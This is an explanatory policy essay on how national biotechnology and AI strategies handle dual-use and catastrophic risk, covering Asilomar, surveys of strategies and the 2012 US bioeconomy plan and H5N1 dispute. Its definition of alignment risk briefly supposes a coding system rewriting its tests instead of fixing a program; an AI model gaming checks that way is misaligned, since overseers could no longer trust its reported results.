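# Why national technology promotion strategies neglect dual-use risk, from biotechnology to AI

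## Promotion strategies, dual-use risk and how to judge neglect

A promotion strategy is a government plan whose stated purpose is to grow a technology or the industry around it. Governments have published many for biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), hoping for new medicines, higher output and an edge over rivals. Both technologies can also cause mass harm, through misuse or by accident. The officials who write a strategy may address that harm in it, leave it to another part of government, or neglect it, and outsiders can easily mistake one for another.

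A ministry of science or industry usually drafts a country's plan for promoting a technology. In the United States the White House often takes the lead, as does the European Commission, the bloc's executive, in the European Union. Plans everywhere contain much the same measures: research money, training, laboratories or computing power, government purchasing, and faster or lighter regulation. In *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security*, Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2023) trace such plans to competition between countries for the economic, health and defense advantages of moving first. Their example is President Biden's September 2022 order on biotechnology, which combined investment, workforce training and streamlined regulation with work on safety and security. Officials often say they want to grow the bioeconomy, meaning economic activity based on biological research,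 resources and manufacturing.

A strategy usually has limited legal force. Ministers can use one to direct the departments under them, and an American presidential order binds federal agencies. But in most systems a strategy cannot release money that the legislature has not approved, and it cannot by itself oblige a company or private laboratory to do anything. Obliging them takes a statute, a regulation made under one, or a condition attached to a license, grant or contract. A promise of safety in a strategy may therefore have no binding rules behind it, and a country may have a strict law even if its strategy contains no such promise.

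### The risks and their names

Biosafety means measures against accidental exposure to, or release of, dangerous organisms. *The Blessing and Curse of Biotechnology* (Langer and Sharma, 2020) describes several accidents, including the 1978 escape of smallpox virus from a research laboratory in Birmingham, England, which killed someone who worked there. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous organisms and related knowledge. The paper's examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed in the 1990s to get strains of Ebola from Central Africa for a weapons program. Some precautions, such as a locked freezer, serve both purposes, but air filters and protective suits do not protect against a trained insider who intends harm.

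Dual-use risk is the risk that knowledge or tools made for good purposes will cause serious harm when other people use them. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made the mousepox virus far deadlier while altering it to make mice infertile. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that the same change might make smallpox deadlier too.

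Policymakers have defined narrower categories within this broad one. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the life-science research judged most open to direct misuse under United States policy. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) report in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that of more than 50,000 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fewer than 800 involved the agents on the policy's list, and reviewers classed ten as DURC. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, as two teams did with H5N1 bird flu in experiments published in 2012. Gene synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers, before supplying them. A University of Alberta team illustrated the case for screening when it rebuilt horsepox,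 another relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had ordered for about $100,000.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on the scale of mass deaths or national breakdown. The standard example, which remains hypothetical, is the release of a contagious pathogen engineered to evade existing vaccines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, find no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. Governments therefore have to judge the danger from forecasts, failed attempts and secret programs discovered later, which makes neglect of it harder to prove than neglect of flooding, for example.

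Alignment risk, which is specific to AI, is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. At the extreme, humans could lose control of the system. In a minor case, a coding system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Vetting users would not prevent this, because no one involved intends harm.

"Dual-use" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In export control, the term covers goods sold commercially that also have military uses, such as sensors or advanced chips. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set out both meanings in *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) and apply both to biotechnology. A strategy can therefore contain a chapter on dual-use exports and nothing on engineered pathogens. The word "risk" can also cause confusion. The same study divides risks into failure to promote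 the bioeconomy and failure to protect it. The first category includes thin research budgets, a shortage of skilled workers and research constraints that foreign competitors do not face. The second includes both the theft of commercial data and biological weapons. The committee declined to rank any of these risks.

### How biosafety became the established concern

The biosafety profession began in weapons work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, American biosafety practitioners first met in 1955 at Fort Detrick, a military site in Maryland, where military personnel attended classified sessions. The civilian rules came twenty years later and responded to a different concern.

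In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg dropped the experiment some months later. The technique, which joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA, spread quickly. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on those that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting.

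The conference took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries on the invitation list, over which Berg had the final say. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* holds that containment should match the estimated risk and sets out four levels of it. The lowest requires little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest includes air locks, showers and negative air pressure. The scientists also added biological barriers, using bacteria and carrier molecules developed so that they could barely survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes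 and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The statement deals throughout with the danger of escape and doesn't mention weapons or any other deliberate misuse.

The organizers of the Asilomar conference deliberately excluded biological weapons from the discussion. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), drawing on the historian Susan Wright's work with the conference tapes, quotes the opening remarks of the biologist David Baltimore. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but ruled the subject out of the meeting. One of the conference's own working groups had just written that military applications were perhaps the greatest hazard and urged a treaty to ban them. On the last morning, some participants repeatedly tried to have the conference declare certain experiments off limits under any circumstances.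 Baltimore and his fellow organizer Paul Berg resisted. Baltimore explained that opinion was split and that a number of people saw the matter as one of free inquiry. Berg then proposed saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment available at the time, a compromise that replaced the objection to their purpose with one about laboratory safety.

Berg later defended the choice in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), arguing that weapons, gene therapy and modified crops all lay far in the future, that three days were barely enough for the hazards at hand, and that others would take up the rest when it became pressing. This is a persuasive account of a crowded meeting, but Berg was wrong to think weapons were far off. The Soviet Union had already begun a program to build them with recombinant DNA, though scientists at Asilomar could not have known that. Baltimore's remarks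 are harder to reconcile with Berg's defense, because they show that at least one organizer did not think the danger was remote. Biological weapons were one of the five themes when scientists met at Asilomar again in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Los Angeles Review of Books).

Donald Fredrickson, the new director of the NIH, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on June 23, 1976. He insisted on guidelines rather than law because scientists would accept them more readily and officials could revise them faster, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The penalty for violating them was loss of NIH funding. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research by statute between 1976 and 1979, and none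 passed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research would now also police it. This is a promoter-regulator conflict, in which one body is responsible for both growing a technology and restraining it. It is hard to tell whether the conflict did any damage here. No epidemic followed, but Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated. If they are right, an epidemic would have been unlikely even under weak regulation.

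The guidelines bind institutions that take NIH funds. It is less clear how far they applied to other institutions. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, while Imperiale and Casadevall describe companies as complying voluntarily. In August 2026 the NIH proposed a replacement that would cover biohazards in general, not only recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new policy would also apply as a condition of NIH awards, according to the NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026).

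For decades, this system did not cover misuse. In 2004 a committee of the National Academies concluded that existing rules on genetic engineering might keep laboratory workers and their surroundings safe, but did not address the use of the research for military or terrorist ends. The committee proposed building on the Asilomar experience. Smith and Kamradt-Scott show that policymakers took this literally. The American policies of 2012 and 2013 on dual-use research relied on institutions and federal agencies to review research that the government funded. Oversight of misuse therefore inherited the scope of a system designed to prevent accidents.

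### Three findings and five questions

Underweighting means giving a risk less attention, money or authority than the government's own risk assessments would justify. Using the government's assessments avoids a dispute over how likely a catastrophe is. A government underweights the risk of an engineered pandemic if it ranks one among the gravest threats to the country but assigns it no budget or responsible agency. Officials who consider such a pandemic a remote danger and spend little on it may be mistaken, but they aren't underweighting it in this sense. The definition's weakness is that it can't be applied to a government that has never assessed the risk.

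A strategy may omit catastrophic risk, mention it without attaching any measure, or leave it to another instrument, such as a statute, a treaty or a separate security plan, which may be binding. None of these findings shows whether the state underweights the risk, because each describes only a document, and the state may act differently.

Asilomar shows why the distinction matters. The *Summary Statement* doesn't mention the weapons risk, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. Baltimore seems to have learned only afterwards, from a US arms control official, that the treaty covered new kinds of weapon as well as old ones, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA. The conference had not left the problem to the treaty, however, and the treaty has no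 provisions for verification. The Soviet Union signed it and continued its biological weapons program. Judging whether the risk was neglected therefore requires looking beyond the *Summary Statement* to the treaty, and then checking whether its members complied.

Five questions help to tell a measure from a mention. They are this reference's own tool, not an established test.

1. Do the authors name catastrophic harm? "Safe and responsible" can cover anything from a skin rash to a pandemic.
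2. Do they attach a duty? There is a duty if some identifiable body must do something, and an outsider could tell whether it had.
3. Is the body in charge separate from the promoter? This is Chargaff's objection in general form.
4. Is there money and a deadline? Without them an agency can put the work off indefinitely and never be in breach.
5. Does the duty reach private actors? Companies sell synthetic DNA and build the most capable AI systems, so a rule that stops at government grants misses much of the activity.

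The answers do not add up to a score, because the second question matters most. Without a duty, a separate body has nothing to enforce and a budget has nothing to pay for. All five questions cover only what is on paper, and an agency with a clear duty and a full budget can still do the job badly.

A strategy for engineering biology, the design of organisms for practical ends, might contain this invented sentence: "The Ministry of Innovation will champion safe and responsible engineering biology and will work with partners to address biosecurity concerns as they arise." The sentence names biosecurity, but "concerns" could mean anything from stolen samples to mass deaths. It imposes no duty, since the ministry could fulfil it by holding one meeting a year. The same ministry would both promote and restrain the technology. The sentence sets no budget or date, and the "partners" are free to decline.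 The finding is that the strategy mentions the risk without committing to any specific measure. If the drafters had added that a statute on DNA synthesis already governs the sale of gene fragments, the finding would be that they had left the risk to that statute, and the five questions would have to be applied to the statute instead.

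## What surveys of national strategies have counted

To apply those five questions, a researcher has to read a strategy and the laws around it closely, which is too slow to be practical for fifty countries. Researchers who compare many countries use content analysis instead. They list themes, called codes, and record which ones appear in each document and sometimes how much text each one fills. These surveys consistently show that governments write mainly about growth. They are much weaker evidence that governments neglect catastrophic risk, because hardly any of the researchers had a code for it.

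### Bioeconomy strategies

*Governance of the bioeconomy* (Dietz, Börner and colleagues, 2018) sorts the measures in 41 national strategies into two groups. Enabling measures help the bioeconomy grow, and include research funding, subsidies, support for industrial clusters and campaigns for public acceptance. Constraining measures limit the harm it may do, through regulation, financial incentives, private certification or international agreements. Almost every government planned at least three of the four types of enabling measure, but 26 of the 41, among them the United States, Russia, Brazil and Argentina, paid little or no attention to risks. Governments that responded to risks preferred mild tools. Fourteen supported private standards and certification, and about half as many proposed state regulation.

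The risks counted here were mostly environmental and social, so these figures don't prove that governments neglected dual-use risk. Dietz and colleagues took their list from the United Nations' 2015 Sustainable Development Goals, and it covers food, poverty, natural resources, climate and health. Governments worried most about land, water and food supply, a legacy of the argument over growing crops for fuel. Only Ireland and Britain registered a health risk, which the researchers describe as harm from "improper use of risky technologies". That description would cover a badly run clinic as well as an engineered pathogen. The British documents in the sample deal with farm technology, bioenergy and food research, so their drafters had little reason to think about pathogens.

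The figure of 26 is weak evidence about dual-use risk. Dietz and colleagues coded bioeconomy strategies, not the separate policies through which governments oversee research. As a result, the United States falls among the countries that paid risks little attention, despite its dual-use research policies of 2012 and 2013.

Proestou, Schulz and Feindt (2023), in *A global analysis of bioeconomy visions in governmental bioeconomy strategies*, come closer to ranking safety among governments' aims. They gathered 78 documents from 50 countries, identified 227 goals and measured the share of the text about goals that went to each category of goal. A passage could count toward several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

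| Category of goal | Average share of text about goals |
|---|---|
| Economic | 66.7% |
| Political, including regulation | 44.5% |
| Environmental, including biosafety | 43.2% |
| Research, innovation and technology | 41.5% |
| Social | 36.1% |

Biosafety makes up 5.9% of the environmental text, ranking seventh of the eight environmental themes that Proestou and colleagues describe, just behind clean energy and far behind the "sustainable economy" at 36.6%. Multiplying two averages puts biosafety at approximately 2.5% of all the text about goals.

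They report no theme for biosecurity, misuse or weapons. This is some evidence that few governments stated biosecurity goals, because the researchers built their list of goals from the documents instead of fixing it beforehand. They picked up goals as rare as reducing global inequality, which fills 0.04% of the text, so they would probably have given biosecurity its own code if many governments had stated it as a goal. However, they may have filed some biosecurity goals under biosafety. They also coded only goals, so they would not have counted a means to a goal, such as a rule that laboratories must screen DNA orders. Dietz and colleagues, by contrast, started from a ready-made list and could not have found a risk that was missing from it.

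The results also depend on the mix of documents. Sixteen of the 78 are bioenergy policies, which have little reason to discuss smallpox. The sample also ends in 2020, before most governments had absorbed the lessons of COVID-19.

*Bioeconomy for sustainable food and agriculture* (Albinelli, Gomez San Juan and colleagues, 2024), a review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), does discuss biosecurity by name. It examines the dedicated strategies of 23 countries and three regions and describes biosafety and biosecurity as an important area of work in them, but it gives three examples and no count. The United States planned investment in managing biological risk, China made the prevention of biosecurity risks one of four key areas in its bioeconomy plan, and South Africa set up a biosecurity hub. The South African hub guards against invading pests and diseases, which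 fits the FAO's definition of biosecurity as protection against the introduction and spread of infectious disease and other harmful organisms. That definition does not mention theft or deliberate release. A search of strategies for the word "biosecurity" would therefore count foot-and-mouth controls together with defenses against bioterrorism.

Unlike these studies, the 2021 Global Health Security Index set out to survey laws, as part of rating how ready 195 countries were for epidemics. The index is a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It shows that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, whether through a law, a responsible agency or a national assessment. This is better evidence of inaction than any tally of strategies, since it concerns what states have put in place. But the index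 relied on public information, so it would have missed unpublished rules. The percentage also gives every country equal weight, although many have little advanced biological research to oversee, so it does not mean that 94% of risky research goes unsupervised.

### AI strategies

In the largest survey of AI strategies, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) checked 205 countries and found that 95 had published a national AI strategy. They coded 74 national documents that they could obtain in English, including updated versions, along with regional strategies from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They identified themes in the texts, then went through every strategy again, scoring each theme one if present and zero if absent, and copying the supporting sentences into a spreadsheet.

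| Theme | National strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Three of the codes mention safety. One covers ensuring "safety and security", another "safe and responsible AI", and the third regulation that addresses "safety and ethical risks". A strategy could receive all three for a few sentences about biased hiring software or unreliable medical tools. No code covers catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Faveri and Bhasin observe that newer plans give more weight to safety frameworks, and suggest that future researchers add codes for them. They also say that many governments adopt the language of ethics without matching commitments, and that fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies focus on legislation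 and regulation.

A much smaller survey, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), found economic competitiveness among the objectives of 95% of strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, ethical or responsible AI in 85% and national security in 45%. "Alignment" in the title refers to the fit between a government's objectives, forecasting methods and choice of policy tools, not to alignment risk.

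The 95% figure comes from a small sample of early strategies. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample as "15-20" strategies and list 20 countries. If all 20 count, 95% means 19 documents, and a single strategy moves any result by five points. They describe a sample running to 2025, but the strategies they list date from 2017 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed how governments discussed AI. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that early strategies were economic documents, but poor evidence about current ones. Azin and Zandhessami also rated how fully each objective was worked out, which makes their survey more informative than a yes-or-no count. Ethical objectives were common but often lacked detail, while economic ones were the most detailed.

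The two surveys also differ on how often national security is an objective. Azin and Zandhessami found it in 45% of the strategies they coded, while Faveri and Bhasin found it in about 20%. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples, since the smaller one is weighted toward rich and powerful states and the larger one includes countries such as Lesotho and Tajikistan. The teams also wrote their own definitions. Either figure alone could mislead readers about how often governments treat AI as a security matter.

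Other researchers did not include safety among their themes. In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They wanted to test the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models, and found little support for it. The United States was grouped with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China with India and Japan. Germany's strategy resembled Saudi Arabia's more than Sweden's. These findings are useful for understanding priorities, but a long chapter on engineered pandemics would not raise a strategy's scores, except perhaps slightly on regulation.

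*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares 25 countries on eight dimensions, from public investment to workforce skills. Two of the dimensions are ethics and environmental sustainability, but none is security. Radu concludes that governments still mostly see their role as supporting innovation.

### African AI strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, come closest to asking about alignment risk. They read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They divide AI safety into proximate and structural concerns. Proximate concerns are harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural concerns are longer-term dangers, including the concentration of power, the weakening of human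 oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

All 14 documents rate "high" for emphasis on development. Nigeria's strategy links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. The safety ratings vary far more.

| Safety rating | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
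| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

A government can receive a high rating without having planned for catastrophe, because Iluobe and Selvan rated the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management in general. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories, which is more than most countries offer. Kenya's covers job losses, the power of technology platforms and foreign control of data. Across all the strategies, the researchers found that governments concentrated on proximate harms and gave structural ones little attention. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that existing frameworks give structural risks no attention at all. The milder version is safer because they publish no separate rating for structural safety, so readers cannot check the claim country by country.

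Deliberate mass harm fits neither of the survey's categories well. The survey counts the misuse of AI for fraud and election interference as proximate, but does not mention biological weapons or other ways of killing large numbers of people. So even this survey, the only one that includes alignment risk in its scheme, has no measure of catastrophic misuse.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give safety too little weight. They accept that a government short of money for hospitals and electricity has reason to give distant dangers lower priority. They also note that disinformation has visible victims and existing regulators can address it, whereas power concentration is diffuse and hard to legislate against. But they argue that the rules for advanced AI are taking shape now, largely without African participation. Only one African country belongs to the international network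 of AI safety institutes, and standards written by outsiders may be poorly suited to African conditions.

That is a good argument for taking part in international rule-making. It does not quite show that the strategies underweight risk, because Iluobe and Selvan do not compare them with the governments' own risk assessments. Some of these governments may never have made one that covers advanced AI. The governments also have little direct influence over alignment risk, since companies elsewhere build nearly all the most capable systems. Misuse is different because a criminal or terrorist group can use a foreign model wherever it is available, and even a government that has only adopted AI has to deal with the consequences.

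### What the counts leave out

No survey measured catastrophic misuse, and none measured alignment risk separately. The table gives the closest category that each team of researchers used.

| Survey | Sample | Closest category | What it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues | 41 bioeconomy strategies | Health risk | Improper use of technology, of any severity |
| Proestou and colleagues | 78 bioeconomy documents | Biosafety | Safety goals; no separate biosecurity theme |
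| Albinelli and colleagues | Strategies of 23 countries and 3 regions | Biosecurity | The spread of disease; deliberate misuse not mentioned |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national and 3 regional AI strategies | Safety; national security | Anything from faulty software to defense |
| Azin and Zandhessami | Up to 20 AI strategies | Ethical AI; national security | General commitments |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 AI strategies | Ethics; regulation | General commitments |
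| Radu | 25 countries' AI strategies | Ethics and responsible AI | General commitments |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 14 African AI strategies and 35 statements | Structural safety | Alignment risk, mixed with power concentration and weak oversight |

Better codes would solve only part of the problem, because how much a government writes about a risk is a poor guide to what it requires anyone to do. Suppose a 20,000-word biotechnology strategy contains one 25-word sentence that makes the use of screened DNA a condition of every public research grant. The sentence takes up about 0.1% of the text, but every laboratory that wants public money has to obey it. Another government might publish a strategy of the same length with a 3,000-word chapter on its commitment to responsible innovation that requires nothing of anyone. Measuring share of text would make the second government appear 120 times as concerned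 about safety, and yes-or-no coding would rate the two equally, so neither method would identify the government with the enforceable rule.

Giving a goal more space in a strategy does not reliably bring it more money either. Environmental goals took up a growing share of bioeconomy strategies after 2015, but Proestou and colleagues cite research showing that governments often failed to put matching resources behind them. Some scholars see the new language as a way to defend the bioeconomy against its critics. Safety language could spread through AI strategies in the same way, and a survey would count it as progress.

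Results also depend on which documents a researcher includes. Dietz and colleagues analysed 41 national bioeconomy strategies in 2018. Proestou and colleagues, whose sample ran to 2020, found only 16 countries with a strategy devoted to the whole bioeconomy. FAO's *Sustainable bioeconomy for agrifood systems transformation* now counts 27. Most of the gap between 41 and 16 must come from different definitions of a bioeconomy strategy, since governments did not abandon 25 strategies in two years.

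How often a survey finds security risks can depend on which documents it includes. Faveri and Bhasin included only strategies that deal with AI alone and apply to a whole country, which ruled out the AI strategy of Canada's defense department and armed forces. They acknowledge that national security may be rare in their results because governments handle it in separate security strategies. Their rule also excludes laws, so their survey covers the European Union's 2025 action plan but not its binding AI Act. Antoine and Chalmers coded the United States' 2025 AI Action Plan, and say that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

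Even documents from the same date can give different impressions of one government. Iluobe and Selvan rate Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety but its leaders' public statements low. Officials may have written the strategy for foreign partners and regulators, while the prime minister was speaking to voters and investors. Or the strategy may contain aspirations that few people in government share. Iluobe and Selvan warn of this, noting that such documents often promise more than a state can soon deliver. Finding out which is true of Ethiopia would mean checking whether an agency is responsible for carrying out the safety measures and whether it has staff and a budget.

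## The United States in 2012: a bioeconomy plan that excluded security

On April 26, 2012, the Obama administration published a plan for growing the bioeconomy, four weeks after issuing a policy on dangerous research. On the morning the plan came out, senators were questioning officials about two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread more easily among mammals. The plan mentioned the risk of misuse but left it to other parts of government, so their powers matter more than the plan's wording.

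### The plan and its footnotes

The White House's *National Bioeconomy Blueprint* (2012) has five objectives: investing in research, moving inventions from the laboratory to the market, reforming regulation, training workers, and encouraging partnerships among companies, universities and government. The *Blueprint* puts American revenue from genetically modified plants and microbes at about $300 billion in 2010, more than 2% of gross domestic product, though it notes that the estimate came from a single consulting firm. Much of the text describes federal programs already under way, such as biofuel grants and a $140 million effort to test drugs on a chip.

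The chapter on regulation, "Reducing Regulatory Barriers", acknowledges that rules are essential for limiting the misuse of technology, but nearly all the measures it lists would make approval faster or cheaper. The Department of Agriculture expected better management and firm deadlines to cut the time for its risk assessments by more than 70%. Two health agencies would review new medical devices at the same time instead of one after the other. The chapter does include a plan to strengthen protections for research participants. On synthetic biology, it promises a more efficient process that also minimizes "safety and security risks", but it does not name a measure or an agency to carry one out. The White House post announcing the plan said that overly burdensome barriers "must be removed" with adequate attention to environmental and health concerns, but did not mention security.

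The National Bioeconomy Blueprint addresses misuse in a short passage that appears twice. It says that altering organisms, or building ones not found in nature, carries risks "if misapplied". It calls the ethical and security issues "top priorities for the Administration" but adds that they "go beyond the scope of this document". The plan does include some security research, listing Department of Homeland Security projects on identifying engineered microbes and on vaccines against foot-and-mouth disease. These projects would help the country respond to an outbreak or an attack, but would not restrain anyone from misusing biotechnology.

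The drafters had narrowed the plan's scope months earlier. In October 2011 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas. Its web page for the request, *National Bioeconomy Blueprint* (2012), lists 135 responses and six areas for comment, which included regulatory barriers but not misuse or biosecurity. The dispute over the bird flu studies reached the press in November, and the drafters then had about five months to reconsider.

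Four footnotes refer readers elsewhere for the excluded issues. One points to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. The Department of Health and Human Services renewed the board's *Charter* (2012) three weeks before the plan came out. Under the charter, the board advises "as requested" on dual-use research that the government conducts or supports. It cannot stop an experiment or a publication. It also can't convene itself, because an employee of the National Institutes of Health calls or approves its meetings and approves every agenda. The board was estimated to cost about $541,000 a year, including four staff.

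Another footnote cites a 2010 report on synthetic biology by a presidential bioethics commission. President Obama had requested the report after scientists built a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. The commission could only make recommendations, and it saw no need for new regulations at that stage. The third footnote cites the 2009 National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats, which set direction for federal agencies but did not bind private laboratories. The last cites a fact sheet about a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds governments.

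The footnotes omit the Select Agent Regulations and the new policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the two instruments that did most to control research with dangerous pathogens. The regulations have the force of law and govern who may possess listed pathogens and toxins, including in private laboratories. A reader who followed the footnotes would have found mostly advice and statements of intent, and would have underestimated what the government was doing.

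### The bird flu studies

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, paid several teams to find out whether the virus could become more contagious. Two of the teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In 2011 they submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

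According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their papers. The advisory board had already proposed a system for identifying such work early, but the government had not put a comprehensive one in place. Officials could therefore intervene only after the experiments were finished, by limiting who could read about them.

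The board reviewed the papers that autumn and unanimously opposed publishing them in full. Members split over what to recommend instead, and the majority chose partial publication. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), released on December 20, made public the board's advice that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed with the recommendations and forwarded them, describing them as non-binding. It also promised secure access to the missing details for scientists with a legitimate need.

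In January, leading flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work while governments considered what to do. In February, a World Health Organization panel favored publishing everything. It thought that restricting access would run into legal difficulties, partly because of an international agreement under which countries share virus samples in return for some of the benefits of research. Countries that supplied samples might stop if the United States withheld the results. HHS had still not set up the secure channel when the board met again in March, so the board in effect had to choose between full publication and none.

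NSABB reconsidered revised versions of both papers on March 29 and 30. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. Most members concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be used immediately to cause harm. They also doubted that the findings would help health officials, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

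New scientific information was only part of the reason for the change. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, testified at the April hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). He said a classified briefing had given many members the impression that full publication would not much increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably damage international cooperation on flu. He also said the government's new research policy was part of the context for the decision.

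Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused the NIH of choosing an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to reverse itself. The NIH replied that it had aimed for the most rigorous scientific review, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The accusation was hard to dismiss because the NIH had paid for both experiments and, under the charter, also controlled the agenda of the meeting about them, although this does not prove Osterholm right.

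In April, the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*). Both journals then published the papers. HHS had no authority over the journals, so their delay had been voluntary, and the editors of *Nature* said they would not consider removing key details from papers in future. Smith and Kamradt-Scott concluded that publication is probably the least practical point at which to control research. They preferred to attach conditions to grants, because many scientists depend on public money and reviewers can act before there are any results to suppress.

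### Oversight through funding

The administration took that approach in *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), dated March 28. It told federal agencies to search their current and proposed projects for work that involved any of 15 agents and toxins, including bird flu, Ebola, smallpox and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The work also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or defeating a vaccine. Agencies then decided which of these projects counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) and wrote a plan to reduce the risk of each. They could ask for changes to an experiment, add security measures, classify the work or withdraw funding. They had to report their findings to the president's homeland security adviser within 60 days, again within 90 days, and then twice a year.

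This was a real duty with deadlines, although the drafters often wrote "should" and "requested" rather than "must". Its main weakness was the fixed list, which included no coronaviruses and would not have covered the Australian mousepox experiment, the standard example of an unexpected dangerous result. The short list saved reviewers from sifting through thousands of harmless projects, but it also led them to look mainly for dangers that experts had already recognized.

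Of the ten NIH projects classed as DURC in the first inventory, seven involved influenza and one each involved anthrax, plague and botulism. All ten came from the 381 projects at outside institutions rather than the 404 run by government scientists. The Congressional Research Service attributes these figures to the NIH as a whole, but Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that had funded the bird flu work, presented them to the Senate as that institute's own count.

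The low NIH count may reflect how rare such experiments were, at least under the definitions then in use, rather than the obvious incentive an agency has to find few problems when it judges its own projects. The Department of Homeland Security, using a different classification, also put only 5 to 10 of its roughly 225 projects a year in the most sensitive tier.

The policy did not apply to research without federal money. Daniel Gerstein, a Homeland Security official, told the senators that private funding and the international nature of biology put much DURC beyond the government's direct control. In September 2014 the administration published a policy in the Federal Register (2014) that made research institutions responsible for review as well. The new policy applied to institutions that received federal money for the life sciences, even when they paid for work with the 15 agents from other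 sources. Companies that took no federal money were still exempt. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* linked the decision to a recent series of accidents at American laboratories.

By then the advisory board that the first footnote in the Blueprint's security passage referred to had almost stopped working. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (July 2014) complained that the board had not met since November 2012, although its charter called for about two meetings a year, and that the government was replacing half its members.

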